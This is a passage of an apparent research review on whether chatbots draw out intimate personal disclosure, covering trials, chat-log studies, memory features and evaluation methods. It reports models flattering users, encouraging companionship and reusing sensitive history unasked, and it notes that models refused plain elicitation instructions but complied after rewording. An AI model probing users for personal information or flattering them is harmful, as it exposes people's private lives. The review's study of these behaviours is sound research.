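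The paper's title calls this disclosure "memory-driven", but the evidence doesn't establish that, because every student talked to an agent with memory and there was no comparison group. The score for perceived memory also averages ratings of whether the agent remembers past conversations and whether it "understands me", so feeling understood, rather than memory, could explain the result. This is also one of 20 such relationships the researchers tested, although it held up when they analysed the data a second way.

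A student can feel free to discuss anything and still disclose little that is personal. Sumida and colleagues had a language model grade the transcripts for vulnerability and depth of disclosure, but they used those grades to predict sudden changes in the students' ratings. They don't report whether the students disclosed more as the sessions went on.

A companion's memory can also put people off. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters, eight of them about memory. One felt more immersed when a companion remembered things unprompted. Another was enjoying karaoke when a companion asked if she was okay, because she had been in low spirits two days earlier. A third said a companion kept returning to the details of a painful experience even when the user tried to change the subject. That companion was pressing for more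 disclosure on a topic the user wanted to drop. If the user refused to answer, a measure that counts only what people say would miss that pressure.

### Repeated exposure or design

In the DeepMind trial, repeated exposure seems to matter more than memory, since most of the increase in disclosure happened without any personalisation. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in people's impressions of a chatbot. In the study, 110 people who already used AI companions talked to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their views of it began to converge on their views of their own companions. So a chatbot may not need to be designed as a companion to create that impression, at least among people who already use companions. The study supports the idea that exposure changes how people see a chatbot, but it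 doesn't establish that exposure increases disclosure.

"Exposure" also covers several changes that happened together. In the DeepMind trial, the topics became more personal during the week and seem to have come in the same order for everyone. A person planning a painful conversation on the fifth day has more to disclose than one listing the qualities of a good friend on the first, even without trusting the chatbot more. Participants also got used to the researchers, the website and the daily questions about intimacy. Any of these changes could have raised the counts.

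The evidence for design is more direct, because researchers assigned the features at random, but the effects are modest or uncertain. Memory was associated with about 10% more counted disclosures on average, and an engaging voice affected only some kinds of disclosure. The effect of a chatbot's own disclosures, which Yi-Chieh Lee and colleagues found over three weeks, also comes from design. A 2025 trial used steering vectors to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship, which shows that researchers can test such features at different levels. Exposure and design may also reinforce each other, since memory has no effect until people return.

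A trial could separate exposure from memory by varying when people start. On the fifth day, some participants would meet the chatbot for the first time, while others would already have talked to it for four days, with or without memory. Everyone would discuss the same topic that day, and the chatbots' other instructions would be identical. The two effects would then be:

exposure = disclosure by returning users without memory − disclosure by newcomers

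memory = disclosure by returning users with memory − disclosure by returning users without memory

A fourth group would spend the first four days writing about the same topics in a private diary, then first use the chatbot on the fifth. If they disclosed as much as the people who returned to a chatbot without memory, the cause would probably be practice in thinking about relationships rather than growing trust in the chatbot. None of these trials had such groups. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the chatbot's effects from those of holidays or the season, because everyone in their trial used a chatbot.

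Researchers would also have to account for dropout. Of the 1,107 people who began the DeepMind conversations, 999 finished, and the dropout rate did not differ between groups. Longer studies lose far more people. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. Only 439 answered again about a year later, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. If people who dislike confiding in a chatbot leave first, average disclosure among those who remain will rise even if nobody discloses more. Researchers should therefore follow up everyone assigned to a group, including those who stop talking to the chatbot.

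## Records, surveys and interviews about chatbots in everyday use

In most of these trials, researchers chose the topics and paid people to talk. Records of everyday use show what people tell a chatbot when they use it for their own reasons. In surveys and interviews, people report what they believe they disclose and why.

### What chat logs contain

Much of the early research used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) used a commercial tool that detects personal identifiers to search samples of WildChat's English conversations. The tool found at least one identifier in more than 70% of queries. Almost 15% mentioned a sensitive topic, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

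The 70% figure is a poor measure of disclosure. Most of the identifiers were names of people and organisations, and some of those people were probably fictional. The tool also missed intimate details that came without a name or number, such as those in a question about how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk. About half of the translation requests contained an identifier, presumably because people paste in whole letters and emails without removing the names.

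WildChat is also an unusual sample. Its users knew that others would read their conversations, and Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that the service attracted requests that were sensitive or banned by OpenAI. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), heavy users dominate WildChat more than they do a random sample of Microsoft's chatbot logs.

In newer studies, researchers ask people to download and donate their complete ChatGPT histories. Donors wrote most of these messages without expecting a researcher to read them. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) collected the histories of 300 regular users in the United States and four European countries, covering December 2022 to January 2026. Zaman and Garimella collected histories from donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) searched those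 donors' conversations for health information.

| Study | Whose messages | How often personal information appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | WildChat users writing in English | Over 70% of queries, counting any detected identifier |
| Karnam and colleagues | 300 regular users in the US and Europe | 22% of turns (a message and its reply), 35% of conversations |
| Zaman and Garimella | Donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan | 34.5% of messages |
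| Zaman and Hoque | 1,057 of the same donors | 21% of conversations, counting health information only |

The teams defined personal information differently, so these figures can't show which group disclosed most. Their labels are also rough. Karnam and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for personal data, and people who checked a sample of its labels found 79% correct. If 22% of turns contain personal data, a program that always answered "none" would be right 78% of the time. The two percentages may not be comparable, though, because the check may also have graded whether GPT-4o identified the right type of data.

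Most of what people disclose is ordinary. In Zaman and Garimella's data, a quarter of the messages with personal information concerned jobs or education, and almost a fifth concerned lifestyle and habits. Sexual and dating activities accounted for 1.7% of these messages and mental health for 1.4%, so about one in 200 of all messages concerned mental health. About two-thirds of the conversations with health information contained either background to a question, such as an age or occupation, or habits such as diet and exercise. Stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness, HIV or drug use, came up in about 1.7% of all conversations. At that rate, the median donor, who had 75 conversations, would have had about one that mentioned such a condition.

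The task explains much of the variation in how much people disclose. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in more than half of conversations about health or mental health, and in more than half of those about job applications and emails. Someone who wants a covering letter has to describe their career, whatever they think of the chatbot.

It is less clear whether people disclose more as they get used to ChatGPT. In Karnam and colleagues' data, the share of participants who revealed something personal rose from 60–70% in the early period to over 90% after OpenAI released GPT-4o. But this measure counts anyone who disclosed at least once, so it would also rise if people used ChatGPT more. Zaman and Garimella counted individual messages. On average, 52% of a person's messages with personal information came in the first half of their history, so the rate per message hardly changed. Disclosure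 did rise daily in the five-day DeepMind trial, but the topics also became more personal.

### What ChatGPT stores

ChatGPT's memory feature saves short notes about a user for later conversations. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the data of 80 people from the collection of 300. They found 2,050 notes, all belonging to 65 of the 80.

The researchers searched the message before each note for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget" to find out whether the user had asked for it. They detected a request for only 84 notes (4%), so ChatGPT apparently created the other 96% unasked. The paper mentions only English search terms, while 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. But Zaman and Hoque used terms in four languages, allowed for misspellings and still found that ChatGPT had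 created 95% of the 7,051 notes in their data automatically.

Dash and colleagues found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 28% of the notes. In 7%, the data belonged to categories the law specially protects, most often health, although OpenAI's documentation said ChatGPT was trained not to remember sensitive information unless the user asked. These percentages are approximate because the model that classified the notes agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time.

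The researchers also found psychological information in 52% of the notes, though most of it was less intimate than that term suggests. Of those notes, 73% included a "desire", a category that covers ordinary preferences and goals. Only 14% recorded an emotion, or about 7% of all notes. Some notes were intimate, such as one about a user's fear of failure in major career decisions.

Most notes stayed close to what the user had written. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, rated 77% of them as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as having weak or no support. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. A stored profile can therefore mix disclosures with unlabelled guesses. Zaman and Hoque add that notes can present a passing problem as a lasting trait, as when someone asks about a cough and ChatGPT records an ongoing condition.

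Storing a disclosure is different from eliciting it, but the trials that followed people over several days suggest that a chatbot with memory may elicit slightly more disclosure in later conversations.

OpenAI has since begun replacing these notes with a new memory system. *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement from the company, describes the older notes as relying on "strong cues", such as an instruction to remember something. That is hard to reconcile with the 96% figure, unless a passing mention of a job or a goal counts as a strong cue. The new system draws on many conversations in the background, without needing a request. It revises its memory as circumstances change and shows users a summary that they can correct. Neither study examined the new system, so the 96% figure applies only to the older notes.

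### What people believe they tell chatbots

*The AI Privacy Problem* (2026) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 US adults by DuckDuckGo, a company that offers privacy tools and its own AI chat service. In the survey, 32% of AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. Among self-described AI enthusiasts, the figure was 56%.

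DuckDuckGo benefits if people distrust other companies' chatbots, and parts of its summary go further than this result. It reports that 43% of parents had told an AI something they had "never shared with another person", compared with 25% of users without children at home. Later in the summary, it uses the same 43% for parents who had confided in an AI but kept the matter from people such as a doctor, a close friend or a child. That is a weaker claim, because many people keep things from a parent or a doctor but tell a partner. Most parents also keep a good deal from their children, which could explain some of the gap between the two groups.

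Respondents to an academic survey reported more caution. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 3,270 UK adults in 2024. About a third used a chatbot at least weekly. Most of these regular users said they did not share sensitive data, half said they removed such data from what they typed, and a few said they had shared something as sensitive as a password.

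These surveys are compatible because they asked about different things, two years apart. Many people probably take "sensitive data" to mean bank account details or passwords, and someone who would never type either might still tell a chatbot about an affair. But in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), more than 80% of respondents rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They considered them more sensitive than emails but less sensitive than text messages and phone calls.

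But many users don't know what happens to these conversations. Grosse and Ebert report that most regular users in the UK survey were unaware that companies can train models on their data and that users can opt out. In DuckDuckGo's survey, only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats.

People's descriptions of their own use can also differ from their records. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who use Character.AI, 237 of whom donated chats. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend" or "partner". Of those who donated chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

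Someone can have one such conversation without using a chatbot mainly for companionship, so this is weaker evidence of underreporting than it looks. Role-play also complicates the count. Users sought emotional or social support in 80% of the donated sessions, but 68% contained romantic role-play, in which a user who confesses heartbreak may be speaking as a character.

In the same survey, people with fewer close relationships were more inclined to disclose to chatbots. The link was weak, since that analysis explained only about 3% of the differences in how inclined people were to disclose. Among those who used chatbots mainly for companionship, the ones who disclosed more reported lower wellbeing. Disclosure may have made them feel worse, or they may have had more to confide because they were already unhappy.

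*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses 3,930 Reddit posts about teenagers' relationships with AI chatbots. It describes young people who turned to companions for comfort and for help in exploring who they were. They could feel guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial. Software judged which posters were probably aged 13 to 17 from clues such as mentions of teachers or exams, and nobody verified their ages. The search also favoured posts about attachment, distress and overuse, so the study can't show how common these experiences are. The paper cites other research in which chatbots asked for personal information, or continued sexual conversations after users had said they were minors.

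### Why people disclose more

Some users confide in a chatbot without believing that it cares about them. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 chatbot users in the United States. The participants described empathy as having five components: understanding, resonating with someone's feelings, caring, expressing empathy and helping. Most considered resonating and caring essential to human empathy and thought that AI lacked both. But they reported that a chatbot's detailed understanding and its usefulness led them to disclose more sensitive information.

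If the interviewees are right, a chatbot can elicit disclosure without convincing anyone that it has feelings. This fits the earlier finding that Clora's deep confessions drew more intimate replies even though students liked and trusted her less. But the researchers recruited only people who had already perceived empathy in a chatbot, and people often misjudge the causes of their own behaviour. The interviews can provide possible reasons why disclosure increases, but they don't measure the size of the increase.

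A chatbot can draw out sensitive details by being useful, without showing any empathy. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), students weighed the risk to their privacy against the quality of the answer and the extra work of hiding details. They tended to disclose sensitive details when they believed the chatbot needed them for a good answer. Some chose not to anonymise their text because they thought this might make the answer even slightly less accurate. One didn't want to use false names because they would have to change them back in the chatbot's answer.

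Users of companion chatbots make finer distinctions. In early 2025, Chiu and Foote (2026) interviewed 15 of them, most of whom mainly used Replika. Chiu and Foote distinguish privacy towards the companion from privacy towards the company that runs it. Participants were very open with the companion, and one explained, "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". Many said they disclosed more over time.

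The same people knew the company might have access to their conversations and chose what to share accordingly. One discussed relationships and sex with a companion chatbot but held back their deepest secrets, describing what they shared as "medium range". Many still felt uncertain or powerless about what the company did with their data, and some had shared more than they intended.

The virtual-interviewer experiments left open whether people fear a listener's immediate reaction or what may happen to the record later. These accounts show that at least some companion users fear both. They are more open with the companion because they are less afraid of being judged, but they limit what they tell it because they distrust the company. People who forget about the company, or never knew that it keeps the record, lack that reason to hold back. However, Chiu and Foote asked their participants directly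 about ownership and control of data, which may have made them sound more careful than they usually are.

### Where the conversations ended up

WildChat shows how hard it is to publish conversations safely. Its users agreed to publication, and its creators used an automated tool to remove identifiers. Mireshghallah and colleagues still found real people's private emails, names and addresses, as well as a passport number. Some details concerned people who had not agreed to publication, such as a student whose marks appeared in a draft reference letter.

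According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, researchers told WildChat's creators about the remaining sensitive data, and the creators took steps to remove it. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) reports that the newest version leaves out some users who asked for removal. Neither step affects copies that people had already downloaded.

Commercial chatbots have also exposed conversations by accident. DuckDuckGo mentions leaks that revealed full names, addresses and ID numbers, and links to a PCMag article about conversations with Anthropic's Claude appearing in Google's search results. It cites a CNN report from May 2026 as evidence that courts and police can demand chats, and a TechCrunch report from July 2026 on the copyright case between *The New York Times* and OpenAI as an example of how chats can become public in a lawsuit. That case has nothing to do with users' private lives, so people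 can't judge from the content of a chat whether it might end up in court.

Advertising and tracking can expose conversations without a leak or a lawsuit. Monteiro and colleagues noted that OpenAI uses the content of conversations to personalise advertisements. *Tracking Conversations* tested 20 chatbot sites with a query about a pregnancy test and found that two exposed the full query in web traffic and four exposed keywords from it.

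### Whether the chatbot drew the disclosure out

A complete chat log includes the chatbot's questions, so it could help show whether the chatbot drew out a disclosure. But both studies of the donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan analysed only what users wrote. Karnam and colleagues also examined ChatGPT's replies, looking for those that ended with a follow-up question, a suggestion or a request for information. They called a turn "successfully steered" if the user went along.

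ChatGPT tried to steer the conversation and users went along in 18.3% of turns. In 24.6% it tried and users did not go along, and in the remaining 57.1% it did not try. After the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the share of conversations in which users went along at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50%. Personal data appeared in about 60% of those conversations, and in about 40% of the conversations where ChatGPT tried to steer but users never went along.

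Part of what looks like elicitation in this pattern comes from the definition. If ChatGPT asks how old someone is and the person answers, the turn counts as both successful steering and disclosure. Longer conversations also give more opportunities for both.

Other patterns in the same data are just as ambiguous. Users disclosed personal data in 26% of turns when ChatGPT used human-like language, such as expressions of sympathy, and in 20% when it didn't. They did so in more than 35% of turns when they treated it as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they treated it as an adviser or assistant. Sympathy may encourage people to open up, but ChatGPT also expresses sympathy because someone has just described a misfortune. Similarly, people may treat the chatbot as a companion because they want to confide in it.

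The release of GPT-4o offers a better comparison because many people kept using ChatGPT while its tendency to end replies with a question changed, and they hadn't chosen that change. Researchers could compare similar requests from the same person shortly before and after the release, counting only new facts the person disclosed after the chatbot's first reply. A sudden increase would suggest that the new model drew out more disclosure, but it wouldn't show that the questions were the cause, because GPT-4o also brought new voice features and a different conversational style.

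## How to test a model with simulated users and with people

Chat logs record only what people told the chatbot they happened to use. A test can keep the user and the request the same, change the model, and compare what each model draws out. The user can be a paid participant or simulated. Simulated users cost less than paid participants and have no real secrets to expose, but because they have nothing to protect, they may not hold back as people do.

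### What to record

A count of disclosures can't separate elicitation from ordinary help, so a test needs several measures.

| Measure | How to record it |
| --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | Give each disclosure a weight, fixed before the test |
| Need | Compare disclosures with a list of the facts each task requires |
| Asking | Count the model's requests for personal information |
| Persistence | Count how often the model asks again after a refusal |
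| Truth | Check answers against known facts |
| Perceived risk | Ask people afterwards how risky, relevant and justified the questions seemed |

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the survey of Character.AI users that also collected donated chats, sorts messages into three levels of sensitivity. Messages with sensitive or emotionally vulnerable content are rated high, those that mention the user without anything sensitive are rated low, and the rest are counted as no disclosure. Unlike the five-level scale of depth, this scheme would probably put a diagnosis stated without feeling in the top level. But that level covers everything from a bad week to a criminal record, so a test of potential harm needs finer weights.

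Counting a model's requests for information is easy, but it misses disclosures that come when a user confirms the model's guess, as in the simulations by Kaneko and colleagues. Recognising persistence also takes some judgement, because a model can ask for the same thing in other words. One participant in the trial by Zhan and colleagues told a chatbot that they would name neither their city nor their region. If a chatbot asks which airport is nearest after a refusal like that, a test should count the question as persistence.

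Answers can be true, false or deliberately vague. In the same trial, some participants gave a name and added that it was fictitious, gave their age as 21 to 25, or said only that they came from a small city. Software that searches for such details may count all of these as full disclosures. Zhan and colleagues could check answers only against basic demographic records, and nobody has such records for secrets. A researcher knows every fact about a simulated user, but the simulated user probably won't lie unless its instructions allow it.

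Tests should measure perceived risk separately from how much people disclose, because the human extraction trials showed that people can feel at ease with a chatbot that is collecting a lot of information about them.

### Excess disclosure, with an example

Excess disclosure is what remains after subtracting the items the task needed. To estimate how much of it a model elicited, a researcher also subtracts the excess that a reference model produces with the same users and tasks:

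excess = items disclosed − items needed

elicited excess = excess with the tested model − excess with the reference model

The figures below are illustrative averages per conversation.

| Model | Items disclosed | Items needed | Excess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Tested | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.9 |

The tested model drew out 1.7 more excess items than the reference model, whose 0.2 represents what people would have volunteered anyway. It also drew out 0.1 more needed items, which counts in its favour. Researchers should report needed items too, because a model could reach zero excess by never asking questions.

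Whether the difference of 1.7 is more than chance depends on how much the excess varies between conversations. Suppose its standard deviation is 2 and each model talks to 50 different users. The standard error of the difference is then √(2²/50 + 2²/50) = 0.4, so 1.7 is more than four standard errors from zero, while a difference of 0.5 could easily be chance. Fifty conversations with the same five simulated users would be much weaker evidence, because one talkative character could affect ten of them.

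If the reference model already asks intrusive questions, the subtraction hides some of the tested model's elicitation. People can also disagree about which facts the chatbot needed. A sleep adviser might say that the woman's separation was essential to understanding her insomnia, while a privacy lawyer might say that the chatbot could have given the same advice without knowing about it. Two people could list the needed facts separately, and the researcher could then report the excess under a strict list and a generous one.

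Weighting can reverse a ranking. Suppose models A and B draw out the following excess items, again as an illustration:

| Model | Ordinary items | Sensitive items | Unweighted total | Total if a sensitive item counts five times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

Model A scores 1.8 on ordinary items and 0.1 on sensitive ones, while model B scores 0.4 and 0.5. With equal weights, model A looks about twice as intrusive, with a total of 1.9 against 0.9. If sensitive items get a weight of w, the totals are equal when 1.8 + 0.1w = 0.4 + 0.5w, which gives w = 3.5, and model B looks worse at any higher weight. Anyone who sets the weight after seeing the results can therefore choose which model looks less intrusive. Researchers should fix the weights in advance and publish the unweighted totals too.

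### Default instructions and instructions to elicit

Researchers need to test a model in two separate runs. To measure its propensity to draw out personal information, they give it the instructions it will have in the finished product and a range of ordinary tasks. To measure its capability, they instruct it to find out as much as it can about the user.

A large excess under default instructions is a reason to change the model or the product, because it would affect ordinary users. If the excess is large only when the model is instructed to elicit disclosure, the concern is who can write such instructions and whether anyone checks them. That result wouldn't justify telling the public that the standard product draws out intimate disclosure. Company policy and law should determine how large an excess triggers action.

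Low scores are harder to interpret. A low default score covers only the tasks in the test, and a model that asks little about recipes may ask a lot about relationships. A low capability score may mean that the model can't draw people out, or only that it refused. The models in the trial by Zhan and colleagues refused when plainly instructed to ask users for personal information, but complied after the researchers reworded the instructions. Testing only the plain instruction would have wrongly suggested that the models lacked the capability. Testers should therefore report refusals separately from success after compliance, and try several wordings of the instructions in a capability run.

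### How earlier disclosures change a model's replies

The five levels of depth come from TraDE (Trajectory-based Disclosure Evaluation), which Kwok and colleagues published in October 2026. It tests whether a user's earlier disclosures change how a model responds to a message.

A language model plays the users. Each user has one of six topics, such as career or family, and one of seven underlying vulnerabilities, such as fear of abandonment. Three conversations for every combination make 7 × 6 × 3 = 126 conversations for each tested model on each disclosure path. A disclosure path is the sequence of depths the user goes through. On one path the user moves gradually from D1 (public facts) to D4 (emotional vulnerability), and on another the user stays at D4 throughout.

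Kwok and colleagues compared the rising path with the one that stays at D4, and a falling path with one that stays at D1. Both paths in a pair ended with the same user message, so a consistent difference between the replies had to come from the conversation history. They repeated this with final messages at all four depths and scored 26 behaviours in four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 832 comparisons, 119 (14.3%) showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The share was similar (14.9%) when the final message disclosed only public facts.

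History most affected whether a model accepted the user's account of their own situation. Acceptance differed in 18 of 32 comparisons. In one example, the user said they were focusing on work and climbing. After the rising path, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B praised this as a smart way to manage energy. After the path that stayed at D4, it called the same explanation a "shield" against what the user really felt.

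It is less clear which part of the history causes this. Changing only the deepest point, its position or the order of disclosures made almost no difference. When depth and the number of turns at that depth changed together, 20.4% of comparisons were significant. Kwok and colleagues conclude that accumulated exposure to deep disclosure matters most. But when they raised the average depth and kept the deepest point and its position fixed, only 0.8% of comparisons were significant. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of depth from the effects of duration or recency.

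The effects of disclosure persisted after the user returned to public facts. When disclosure rose to D4, 38 combinations of model and behaviour gave different results from those in a conversation that stayed at D1. After four more turns of public facts, 30 still did, though the median effect had shrunk to 58% of its original size. In one conversation, the user mentioned panic attacks, then moved on to schedules and coursework. When they later said they needed to find the marking criteria for a project, GPT-5.6 Sol told them what to do if searching started another panic attack.

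Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with human supporters in a 2021 collection of emotional-support conversations. Since people don't follow set paths, the researchers searched for conversations, or opening stretches of them, in which depth had risen or fallen much as it does on those paths. All eight models showed more empathy, validation and agreement than the humans on every path. The table below shows how many of the eight also differed from the humans in how their behaviour changed during a conversation.

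| Behaviour | User opens up | User draws back | User opens up, then draws back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting the user's framing | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Flattery or agreement | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Validation, on a sycophancy benchmark | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Validation, on a benchmark of human-like behaviour | 7 | 4 | 6 |

For the first three behaviours, models differed from people mainly when the user drew back. In one human conversation, the supporter reassured someone who was anxious about a test, but once the talk became more factual, the supporter just asked what they had scored. When a user mentioned a tight budget, GPT-4.1 offered practical encouragement before the user's deepest disclosure and emotional reassurance after it. The last row shows the opposite pattern for a closely related behaviour, so the finding depends partly on how the benchmark defines validation. The human and model conversations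 also had different content, which may explain some of the gap.

A model that keeps responding to an earlier disclosure might lead the user back to it. TraDE can't show whether this happens, because the researchers decide in advance how deep the user's disclosure will be at every turn. A model that asks probing questions and one that changes the subject therefore receive equally intimate messages. TraDE measures responses to disclosure. To measure elicitation, it would need users whose disclosure depends on the model's replies.

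### Human-like behaviour, companionship and memory

Three other benchmarks measure behaviour that could contribute to elicitation. None counts what users go on to disclose.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduced AnthroBench, a test for 14 human-like behaviours, including empathy, validation and claims to have a body or a personal history. A simulated user has 960 five-turn conversations with each model. For nine of the behaviours, at least half of the conversations in which the behaviour appeared first showed it after the opening turn, so a test with one message and one reply would miss those cases.

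To check that these behaviours matter to people, Ibrahim and colleagues had 1,101 participants talk to a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that showed either many or few of them. Participants rated the more human-like version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other 3.25. The researchers didn't compare how much the two groups disclosed, which would have been a useful addition. Their AnthroBench results cover models from 2024, which all had similar profiles. Kwok and colleagues applied some of the measures to newer models in 2026 and found that all eight showed more empathy than the human supporters. The gap ranged from 0.14 to 0.59 across models and paths. AnthroBench records a behaviour as present or absent, so this probably means that 14 to 59 more replies in every hundred showed empathy.

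*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tests how models answer people who treat them as companions. The researchers studied 53 detailed Reddit posts about relationships with chatbots and had language models write 368 similar messages, such as one thanking the chatbot for being the only one who truly understands. A single automated judge rates whether each reply encourages companionship or maintains boundaries, for instance by suggesting that the user talk to friends. All four models in the study encouraged companionship more than they maintained boundaries.

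INTIMA's user retention category comes close to measuring how much a model asks. It covers follow-up questions and other ways of keeping the conversation going beyond what the user needs to know. In the 2026 comparison, all eight models scored higher on it than human supporters, on every path. But the category includes offers to keep chatting as well as personal questions. INTIMA also stops after one reply, so it can't show whether the user answered or whether the model asked again after a refusal.

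A chatbot can also bring up something intimate that the user disclosed long ago. *HUSH-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 2,400 everyday requests from invented people whose chat histories contain a planted sensitive disclosure. One person asks for a low-key Saturday plan that will help them feel like themselves again. Their history includes painting, cycling, a gender transition and a support group. A chatbot could suggest sketching and a bike ride, but if it tells them to reconnect with the LGBTQ community, it uses sensitive history that the user didn't ask it to use.

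A judge scores each reply from 0 to 100 for unrequested use of earlier information. The table below gives the average scores. In the last two columns, a memory system called Mem0 chose which parts of the history the model saw. For the final column, the instructions also included one sentence asking for restraint.

| Model | No history | Whole history | Mem0 | Mem0 with restraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
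| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | 11.2 | 11.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.3 | 70.9 | 72.0 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.1 | 83.0 | 71.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 | 82.2 | 71.1 | 0.1 |

The propensity depends heavily on instructions, since a one-sentence instruction removed almost all of it. Filtering the history reduced it much less. Mem0 passed on the planted disclosure in only 23% of cases, but scores were similar whether it did or not, probably because other sensitive details got through.

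Xu and colleagues assume that a chatbot should use sensitive history only when the current message gives it a reason, but some users would want more continuity. HUSH-Bench also scores single replies to ten invented people. A reply that mentions the support group would get the same score whether it prompted the user to say more or made them regret having mentioned the group.

### Whether simulated users hold back like people

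Real people may hold back because they could lose a marriage or because an employer might read the log. A simulated user faces neither risk, and a language model with only general training tends to play the part helpfully and answer whatever it is asked. This ruins a test of elicitation, because the tested model that asks the most questions will always obtain the most disclosure.

In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to build a simulated user whose disclosures depend on how much it trusts the agent. It has a hidden trust level from 0 to 4. Below level 2 it discloses only surface facts. At levels 2 and 3 it may talk about feelings, and at level 4 it may reveal deep vulnerabilities, but it doesn't have to do either. A reply that accurately names what the user feels raises trust to 2, and further good replies can raise it to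 4, one level at a time. Judging or lecturing lowers it by one level.

To check whether this works, Liu and colleagues had the same simulated people talk to a considerate companion and an inconsiderate one. They scored 1 if a person talked about feelings only to the considerate companion, −1 if only to the other, and 0 if there was no difference. An ordinary language model playing the people averaged 0.09 in Chinese and 0.14 in English, so the companion's behaviour hardly mattered. After the model was trained on conversations that followed the trust rules, the averages rose to 0.53 and 0.68.

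Real people follow the rules only partly. In 999 real conversations with a companion chatbot, people shared deep material more often after the chatbot had earned the relevant level of trust. But the amount by which trust rose did not reliably predict how deeply a person eventually disclosed. The apparent link between the two shrank from 0.49 to 0.15, with a confidence interval that included zero, when separate judge calls assessed the person and the chatbot.

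Some of the rules also look odd. A bland reply drops trust from 4 to 1, while a lecture drops it only to 3. The ladder is based on the assumption that people open up gradually, so this simulated user would probably have withheld what the woman with insomnia told her chatbot. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules specify how the simulated user behaves and don't describe how people disclose.

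Simulated users can seem human without behaving like the people they represent. When five members of the research team saw a real person's next message beside the simulator's, they mistook the simulator's for the real one in 37.8% of judgements, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. But when they compared whole conversations in another task, they chose the simulator as more like a real person 68.3% of the time. The simulated user in AnthroBench also scored highly for human-likeness. A simulator that people rate as convincing may still disclose far more than a real person would.

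*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) provides more direct evidence on privacy decisions. Nine language models tried to predict how 1,000 real people had answered questions about sharing data, such as how often they give a chatbot their name or phone number. The models received details of each person's experience with AI and attitude to privacy, plus demographics where available. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4% of answers. Larger models and longer reasoning hardly improved accuracy.

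That figure is less bad than it sounds, because most questions had four or five possible answers and a near miss counted as wrong. Errors about individuals might also cancel out in an average, but some seem to go in one direction. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to simulate, and Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models associated experience with willingness to share, when many experienced users are more guarded. All four models they examined by topic did worst on healthcare, where realistic users matter most for a test of elicitation. The answers also came from questionnaires, so the study doesn't show whether models can predict what people disclose during a conversation.

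The choice of simulator can change a test's result. Liu and colleagues ran 12 chatbots on an existing companion benchmark with several simulated users. When a general-purpose model played the user, every chatbot scored higher, by 0.521 points, but no chatbot moved more than two places in the ranking. When they trained the simulator without the trust rules for individual disclosures, the scores barely changed, but some chatbots moved three places. When they repeated the original test, no chatbot moved more than one place.

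A pass mark set with one simulator may therefore not be valid with another. Comparing a model's excess disclosure with that of a reference model helps if a talkative simulator adds the same amount to both scores. If the simulator doubles both scores, the difference in the earlier example grows from 1.7 to 3.4 although neither model has changed. Researchers should repeat a test with at least two kinds of simulator, then run a smaller trial with people to see whether the difference between the models holds.

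### Automated judges

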